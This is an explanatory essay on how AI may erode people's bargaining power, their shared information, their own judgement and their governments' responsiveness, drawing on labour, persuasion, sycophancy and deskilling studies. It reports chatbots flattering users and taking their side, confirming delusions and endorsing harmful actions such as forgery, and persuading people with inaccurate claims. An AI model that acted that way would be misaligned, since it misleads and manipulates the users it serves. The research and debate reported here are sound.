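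The effects might also spread to older workers. In the American data, young people lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced people gained in jobs that rely on practice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by experience and exposure to AI, so it should show whether workers in their thirties and forties begin to fall behind. It would be a worse sign if their pay kept falling towards the price of the software, because that would suggest they had no better-paid task to move to.

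The labour share is harder to interpret. In one of Korinek and Suh's cases, capital doesn't quite keep up with automation, and the labour share rises towards 100% while wages keep growing. In Restrepo's model, it falls towards zero while wages hold steady. The labour share is more informative alongside pay and what happens to people who lose their jobs.

### Losing income and losing bargaining power

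A worker has bargaining power when her employer would lose a lot if she refused to work. People can lose bargaining power without losing income, and vice versa. A ship's pilot whose pay falls behind inflation has lost real income, but she keeps her bargaining power because the port still can't open without her.

Korinek and Suh's equations show that a strike can lose most of its effect on output while wages stay the same. If half of all workers strike when machines can do 60% of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital, output falls by 40%, because the automated tasks are worth less without the human ones. If machines can do every task, the same strike reduces output by only 9%. If capital then grows to 99 units, the reduction is 0.5%. Wages are the same in the last two cases, so workers could not tell from their pay alone that a strike had become almost harmless.

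Restrepo makes the same point, writing that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed." His result that total wages would not fall below their old level therefore does little to address the main worry of Kulveit and colleagues, which is that people will lose influence. Income from capital could replace lost wages, but it would not restore the power to strike.

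None of the employment studies measures bargaining power directly. Unemployment of 4% and a shrinking labour force would normally help workers win higher pay, yet wages have recently grown more slowly than prices. That might be an early sign of weaker bargaining power, or it might mean that pay takes time to catch up with inflation. Researchers could learn more by checking whether workers who strike at highly automated firms win smaller concessions than those who strike elsewhere.

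Moving into supervision could give some workers more bargaining power for a while. If one person oversees software that does the work of twenty clerks, she can halt all of it by walking out, which no single clerk could do. The other nineteen clerks have no such power, and she will lose hers if the company can get software to do the supervising.

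## Whether AI is degrading the information people share

People who have lost their bargaining power at work can still vote, protest and organise, but to do these things together they have to agree on some basic facts. Grey and Segerie warn that AI-generated content threatens this agreement by making it harder to tell truth from fiction. Whoever controls a persuasive chatbot could also use it to change people's opinions. Even accurate AI summaries could take readers and income from the people who gather reliable information, and some newspapers could close as a result. If everyone draws on the same few models, what people write and read could also become more alike.

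### Cheap falsehoods

To mislead voters with a fake story, someone has to write it, get it in front of them and make them believe it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that language models can produce disinformation cheaply and in bulk, and that it is roughly as persuasive as text by human writers. People who use these models to write fake stories still need a way to get them in front of voters.

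In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from the web and estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. Detectors make mistakes, so the figure is approximate. Graphite also found that AI had written only about one in seven of the articles that ranked in Google's search results, which suggests that AI text makes up a much smaller share of what people see than of what is published.

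By early 2025, disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results. Bales accepts this even though he argues that AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but he warns that it could change as the technology improves.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Chatbots can also spread falsehoods that nobody intended. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem.

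The most common problem was poor sourcing, such as citing an article that didn't support the claim, which affected 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, so the overall figure isn't the share of answers that were false. The assistants did worst on fast-moving or complicated stories and best on simple facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they aren't neutral judges, but they also reported progress. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one.

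In July 2026 the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but other groups have run newer tests. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of 12,542 chatbot answers from spring 2026, in which about 30% contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used AI judges that agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. The judges are too imprecise to separate Claude from Grok, but their errors probably can't explain the gap between 9% and 43%.

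Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a higher error rate for questions about elections, at nearly 36%. The audit came out in May, so it can't show whether wrong answers changed any votes in the US midterms that November.

Whether these errors leave people worse informed depends on where they would otherwise have looked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 13% of eligible UK voters said in a survey that they had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The institute also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched subjects such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false claims fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers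 told the chatbots to be persuasive.

The audits and the trials conflict less than they seem to, because an answer can cite the wrong article and still teach its reader something true. Search engines also lead people to false pages. The trials covered long-running issues, while the assistants the EBU tested struggled most with recent events. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test of false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

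The British charity Full Fact has had mixed results when testing AI chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated answers or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. In a separate test of fake images and false claims, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation even after the charity had published a correction.

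### Chatbots that try to persuade

Unlike a fake story, a persuasive chatbot can answer objections. A campaign instructs or trains it to argue for a position, and some of the people who talk to it change their minds. This can affect politics only if the change lasts and enough people talk to the chatbot.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test of whether chatbots can change political opinions, with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for about nine minutes and rated it again. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed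 at the start.

Telling the models about a user's views and background added only about 0.4 points to their effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling them to use facts and evidence helped more, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as a much larger commercial system achieved, so a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot.

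The chatbots were fairly accurate overall, with 81% of their claims rated as accurate. But most of the changes that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies predicted to persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
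| Training on past conversations that persuaded people | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make facts up | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that persuasiveness depended on how many claims a chatbot made, and that false claims didn't persuade better than true ones. The most persuasive versions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average version made about six, 16% of them inaccurate. The error rate may be higher because a model told to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence.

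A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

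Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign persuaded one voter in ten to have a single such conversation, and each of them moved by 1.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.2 points. That could matter in a very close election, but a rival campaign could do the same, and few people would choose to argue with a political chatbot for a quarter of an hour without pay. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated conversations, which might have a larger effect.

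Real candidates may also be harder to argue for than policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people. Talking to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot then responded to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true, so a chatbot can persuade people without misleading them. But in other experiments, cited in the 2026 study, AI talked people into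 conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot corrects or spreads false beliefs depends on what its operator wants, and participants in the 2026 study could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

Software may be able to help check claims, since it can work faster than any team of people. In the 2025 experiments, an AI model that could search the web graded all 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

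### Fewer readers for the people who find things out

A newspaper has to pay a reporter to spend a week covering a trial. If people read an AI summary of her article instead of visiting the newspaper's website, the paper loses advertising and subscription revenue. It may then send nobody to the next trial, leaving no article for the AI to summarise.

The evidence for the first step is strong. By mid-2026, Google was showing AI Overviews, its summaries above the search results, on about 40% of US searches. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which showing an overview reduced a search's clicks to websites by about 40%. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as any others, websites are losing about 16% of their clicks from Google (0.4 × 0.4). One of the experiments found no gain in user satisfaction, according to *Measuring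 Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Few readers follow the links inside AI overviews. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a study of nearly 69,000 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an overview and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link in the overview itself about 1% of the time. People may get overviews mainly for simple questions that need no further reading, so the experiments are better evidence that overviews cause people to click less.

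The loss differs between sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived where Google didn't yet show overviews by default. After the US launch in May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits dropped by 12% to 14%. Reddit gained commenters, perhaps because the overviews often cite it.

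Publishers' own figures are harder to interpret. In a mid-2025 survey of premium publishers, visits from Google had fallen by a median of 10% over the year. Google's AI overviews then appeared on about 15% of US searches, which would imply a loss of about 6%. Either these publishers cover subjects that attract more overviews, or something else also reduced their traffic.

Evidence that people produce less as a result is more limited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found programmers asked fewer questions on the help site Stack Overflow after ChatGPT came out. Liu cites a study that found photographers whose pictures went into an AI training set uploaded less and were more likely to leave the platform. Neither group resembles a newsroom, so it would be more direct to count how many court hearings or council meetings reporters attend as search traffic falls.

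Publishers had complained that they couldn't keep their work out of the overviews without disappearing from Google's search results. Google removed that penalty on 31 August 2026. Liu found that a week later more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers still appeared in the overviews, and there was no sign of departures by mid-November. A site that leaves alone loses its few remaining clicks, while Google can summarise a competitor instead. Publishers might do better if they left or negotiated together, so staying doesn't show that they are content.

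### Growing sameness

People who ask the same model for ideas may produce more similar work, even if each person's work improves. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. All the AI ideas came from the same model, so the effect might be weaker if people used many different models.

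The models differ, at least on political questions. In Forum AI's audit, nearly a quarter of answers failed a neutrality test. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. Users of the same chatbot may therefore become more alike while growing less like users of another.

Sameness could also build up as new models are trained on the output of old ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the generation before. Rare content disappeared first, and later the text became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. This "model collapse" caused much alarm.

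The alarm now looks exaggerated, because developers don't throw away their human-written text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Suppose a simple statistical model trained on real data has an error of E. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, the error after n generations is n × E. If developers keep all the earlier data, the error is at most

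E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64E. After ten generations, that is 10E in the first case and at most 1.55E in the second. Each new batch of synthetic data is a smaller part of the total, so its mistakes count for less. Experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

However, old text doesn't cover this year's events, so developers also need new reporting. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as misinformation sites do, according to research that Liu cites. If developers respect those blocks and don't pay for access, the recent text they collect will contain too much from the least reliable sources.

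### False beliefs or lost trust in true ones

Widespread falsehoods could harm even people who don't believe them. If a reader sees 100 reports, of which 90 are true, she can believe all of them and be right 90% of the time. If AI adds 80 convincing fakes, only 90 of the 180 reports are true. If she can't tell which ones, she might sensibly stop believing any of them, and she would then miss 90 true reports. A politician caught on a genuine recording could also claim that AI had made it. Bales counts distrust of reliable information as a harm alongside false belief.

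Readers can protect themselves by trusting only outlets with a good record, and then the number of fakes elsewhere hardly matters. AI summaries make this harder because they mix sources and may attribute mistakes to an outlet that didn't make them. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU audit, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors, though people don't always act as they tell surveys they would. Even so, a careful newspaper could lose its reputation through someone else's errors while it is also losing readers.

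Advanced Television reports that trust in news fell to 37% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, the lowest level since 2015, and that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, since so few people use them for news. Lower trust isn't always harmful, because some outlets deserve less of it.

AI could deceive people into believing more false claims, or make them so suspicious that they believe fewer true ones. To tell these harms apart, researchers have to measure belief in both true and false claims. The UK AI Security Institute's trials measured both and found neither harm. But the participants had agreed to research a subject, and the sessions were short. The trials couldn't detect what happens to people who have decided that nothing online is worth checking, or whose local paper has closed.

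## Whether people are giving up their own judgement and skills

People can lose their own judgement even when nobody is using AI to persuade them, by asking an AI assistant what to believe or do and accepting the answer. They can also lose skills by letting AI do the work that would have kept them in practice.

### When people ask an assistant to decide

The largest field study of this question, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", which occurs when, in a given situation, a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions aren't true to their own values.

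In their example, a resident is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland when endangered species live there, which distorts her beliefs. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about nature, which distorts her value judgement. Or she might know the facts and what she values but be short of time, and send the council a comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express her view. That distorts her action, but she could still write a better comment herself next time, so situational disempowerment can happen without any loss of skill.

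The researchers couldn't observe people's values directly, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. Doctors have similar potential to mislead patients but usually don't. One Claude model first screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. In a test against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs.

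| What becomes distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's view of right and wrong | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

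The researchers found signs of distorted action in slightly more conversations than had severe potential for it, because they also looked for those signs in moderate cases, which were much more common. If 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Opus 4.5 also graded four "amplifying factors": whether users treated the assistant as an authority, became attached to it, depended on it to get through the day, or were vulnerable, for instance after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis. Distortion was generally more likely when these factors were more severe. About 1 conversation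 in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

When the assistant distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with something they already suspected, particularly about what another person was thinking. It seldom did so by inventing facts. Some users described ordinary coincidences as proof that people were stalking them, and the assistant emphatically agreed. Others asked for messages to send to a partner word for word, and a few came back to say they regretted sending them. Anthropic concludes that these users weren't passive victims of manipulation, since they asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely questioned what they got.

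If someone sends an AI-written message and regrets it a week later, the transcript shows this only if they return to the same conversation and mention it, so actual distortion could be more common than these figures suggest. It could also be less common, because even a low rate of grading errors can inflate the count of something rare. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would come to 0.05% of all conversations, most of the reported 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the assistant, when the same person might have asked a friend who was just as quick to agree.

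The study also comes from the product's developer, Anthropic, which has an interest in low numbers, and a Claude model graded the conversations. But two of the four researchers work elsewhere and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they might be inclined to find the problem they had warned about. The team published its grading instructions, so an outside group could apply them to another company's assistant, which would be the most useful check.

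### A rising rate and satisfied users

To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects can't fully explain the rise. But the people leaving ratings may have changed. As assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the ratings.

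Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made a judgement that wasn't really theirs. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss these false beliefs, even if it noticed the actions users regretted.

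This matters because developers often train assistants with a preference model, software that predicts which of several replies people would like best. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When it chose among up to 32 replies to each prompt, its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as the replies were on average. So the model didn't strongly favour disempowering replies, but training with it wouldn't remove them.

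### Assistants that agree too much

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

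In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. In another experiment, participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

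The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so part of the gap may have come from the disapproving AI making people doubt themselves. Two of the same researchers later worked on *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which did include a neutral AI. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. The two teams asked different questions, but this result suggests that the first experiments may overstate the harm from flattery alone.

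Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day or had no AI. People whose AI was sycophantic felt better understood than those whose AI was neutral. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent just as much time with other people. The effects are small, and three weeks is too short to know whether they would grow or fade.

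People may choose sycophantic assistants even when they have alternatives. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one valued its objectivity. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic than its older ones, so companies can reduce the problem. But a company that reduces sycophancy more than its rivals do might lose customers.

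Cheng also worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford University, 2026). That is plausible, since people get better at awkward conversations partly by having them. But none of these experiments tested it, because they measured what people felt and intended rather than how well they handled a real argument.

### AI companions

Some people turn to AI for company as well as advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys in which 12% of US teenagers and over 20% of young adults said they used chatbots for personal support. In the Claude.ai data, users showed severe attachment in about 1 conversation in 1,200. Strongly attached users most often treated the assistant as a therapist or a romantic partner.

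The trials provide little evidence that chatbot companionship improves well-being or does the serious harm some people fear. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use might have made them lonely, or lonely people might have used it more. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained use that found no lasting benefit to well-being.

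An average can hide severe harm to a few people. If one user in 1,200 became severely attached, a trial with a thousand participants would probably include one such person or none. Researchers can find those people more easily in transcripts, but can't tell from transcripts whether the assistant caused their difficulties. About a quarter of the conversations in which users depended heavily on Claude involved people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. For them, the assistant may be a poor substitute for human help but still better than nothing.

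### Learning less with help

Experiments on skills usually let some people use AI for a while, then take it away and compare them with people who never had it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this in maths lessons with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). One group practised with a tool much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second with an AI tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, and a third with only their books and notes.

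The ChatGPT group did 48% better than the third group during practice but 17% worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. The tutor group did 127% better than the third group in practice and about as well in the exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the ChatGPT-like tool solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but its errors didn't seem to explain the worse exam results. More likely, pupils did worse because they asked it for solutions and skipped the thinking. They believed they had learned as much as everyone else.

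Even a few minutes of AI help can affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, and weaker participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying. When the researchers fixed this in a second experiment, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so some may have lost interest when the AI was removed.

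How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The 37 people who had access but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI. That gap probably reflects differences between the people who chose to work without help and everyone else. Similar differences could explain some of the gap between hints and answers, even though all the groups had done about equally well in a test beforehand.

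AI can also improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who could use ordinary AI tools scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Students who used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it draft the essay wrote better essays only while they had access to it.

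The studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of learning. People learn to add fractions mostly by adding fractions, so an AI that does the adding takes away their practice, but a student who wants to know why carbon capture is expensive can learn a lot from a good explanation. Two later experiments fit this account. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, later skill depended more on how much reasoning people still did for themselves than on how often they asked for help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help did not do reliably better or worse without it than people who had never had help. However, those who had explained their reasoning to the AI in at least 40% of their messages did better, though they had chosen to explain it and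 may have been keener players to begin with.

Pupils could also learn less because of how their teachers use AI. FutureEd describes a follow-up study in which Alp Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, and others tracked 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. Sungu suspects that teachers are letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little of their own input, and that the quality suffers.

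### Losing a skill one already had

Most of these experiments show people failing to gain a skill rather than experts losing one. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI to help spot them, and in 22.4% afterwards.

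The finding fits this pathway, because performance without AI fell below its earlier level. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods and didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so the drop might have come from healthier patients or busier doctors in the second period. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to do part of their work without AI and then compare everyone's unaided results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a study in which AI improved people's performance on a different task, with no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

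Even if AI did cause the whole decline, patients could still be better off. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 32.4% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it. Overall detection would match the old rate of 28.4% if they used AI in 60% of procedures (0.6 × 32.4 + 0.4 × 22.4 = 28.4), and exceed it if they used AI more often. The lost skill would matter mainly when the system failed or when the hospital wanted to stop paying for it. The hospital would also find it hard to refuse a higher price if its doctors could no longer work well without the software.

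Institutions can protect a skill if they decide it is worth the effort. The US aviation regulator, for example, has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so they can still fly safely when it fails. It is less clear who would protect skills that no regulator oversees, especially if firms cut back on training because they expect AI to take over the work.

### When losing a skill costs people agency

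*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values. It gives the example of navigating by the stars, which few people can now do, though hardly anyone feels less free as a result.

Losing a skill is most dangerous when people can't otherwise detect errors, when they have no alternative, or when they used the skill to decide what they wanted. Satellite navigation is a reassuring case because the driver still chooses the destination, usually finds out if the directions were wrong, and can buy another brand, read a map or ask a passer-by if the device breaks. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma may not find out for years, so he can't correct the mistake or know to look for a better doctor. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband is asking it to choose the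 goal as well as the way to reach it.

These conditions concern individuals, but a society also depends on many skills that most of its members never had. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, therefore asks what a whole public must remain able to do. He imagines AI that carries out every task perfectly once someone has set the goal, because an argument for human learning that rested on AI's mistakes would weaken with every improvement. Even then, he argues, people would need to be able to:

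- set and revise the goals that AI serves
- give reasons for relying on its results
- challenge decisions and get a remedy
- refuse to use a system, and rebuild the work without it
- take part in the shared activities through which people learn to judge.

Yao calls the erosion of these abilities capacity dissolution. It differs from ordinary deskilling because the work may keep getting better while fewer people can question it. Suppose an office that pays housing benefit uses AI to classify applicants. The letters become clearer and the decisions more consistent. Then a tenant asks why the rules treat her brother's occasional gifts as income, and nobody she can reach can explain or change the rule, even if an expert somewhere still understands the system. Each time people successfully delegate a decision, they also miss a chance to practise judgement, so their abilities can decline unnoticed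 until someone has to explain or reverse a decision.

He isn't arguing that everybody must understand everything. Citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives, which is compatible with democracy as long as they can criticise those representatives and vote them out. Similarly, some people could build AI systems, others could interpret them, and those affected could challenge the results. He also doesn't want to preserve difficulty for its own sake. Asking a manager to state a goal before an AI optimises for it may be useful friction, while a badly designed appeal form only keeps people out.

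Yao's conclusion follows partly from his assumption that AI has no rightful authority to choose goals, so people must keep choosing them. Davidson, who thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let wise and trustworthy AI make important decisions, might reject that assumption. But Davidson's proposal also needs people who can tell whether the AI is wise and trustworthy, at least before they hand over power they may be unable to take back.

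Yao also offers no measurements to support the argument. Many tenants couldn't get a useful explanation from a benefits office before AI either, so researchers would need to know how often people understood decisions and got them overturned in the past. They could then check whether officials can still explain a random sample of cases, and whether appeals still succeed when the original decision was wrong.

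AI might even enable more people to challenge decisions. The tenant could ask an assistant to explain the rule in her own language and help her draft an appeal she might never have managed alone. That would increase her agency if she understood the appeal and it made the case she wanted to make. If she sent it without being able to tell whether it made her case, she would be in much the same position as the resident whose comment about the forest didn't express her view.

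## Whether governments will stay able and willing to serve their citizens

Governance can weaken through a lack of ability or a lack of will, and the two have different causes. When the tenant can't get an explanation from the benefits office, officials may want to help her but no longer understand the software that applies their rules. Or they may understand it and leave a bad rule in place because nobody in government loses anything by it.

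Inability and unwillingness to serve citizens need different remedies. Expert staff and better software would help a government that wants to serve people but can't. The same improvements could make an indifferent government more dangerous by helping it watch, tax and police people more effectively.

### Why states have needed their citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive to their subjects largely because rulers needed to pay for wars. Armies required money, food and recruits, which people resisted handing over. Rulers who couldn't simply seize these things had to bargain, and over the centuries they conceded rights, courts and parliaments in return. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's work and expect AI to weaken three of the resulting ties between states and their citizens.

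Taxes give governments the most obvious reason to serve their citizens. A government that relies on taxes from wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and in work, and loses revenue if they stop paying. If 80% of its revenue comes from taxes on people's pay and spending, and a tenth of those people refuse to pay, it loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and people only 20%, the same refusal would cost it 2%.

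Soldiers and police can protect protesters, as well as parliaments, by refusing orders. Protesters would lose that protection if AI replaced the soldiers and police. A government that used AI to spot protests before they grew would also have less reason to fear them.

The law depends on people too. A tax inspector can overlook an honest mistake, and a clerk can tell an applicant which box she forgot to tick. If AI drafted, interpreted and applied the law, officials would have fewer chances to soften a harsh rule or delay an unjust order. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws might become so complex that people couldn't use them without AI. But officials can also use their discretion to take bribes or favour people like themselves, so some citizens would be better off without it.

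Many states have already stopped needing most of their citizens as soldiers, which is a partial test of whether people keep their rights when governments need them less. Britain discharged its last conscripts in 1963 and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Neither took the vote away from people because it no longer needed to conscript them, so rights can outlast a need that helped to create them. But both governments still needed people as workers, taxpayers and officials, so their experience is weak evidence about a state that no longer needs citizens for anything.

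### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Many countries with valuable oil or minerals have grown slowly and left most of their people poor, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". A government with an oil field can fund itself without a productive population, so it gains little from educating its people. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to give governments and companies everywhere similarly little reason to invest in people.

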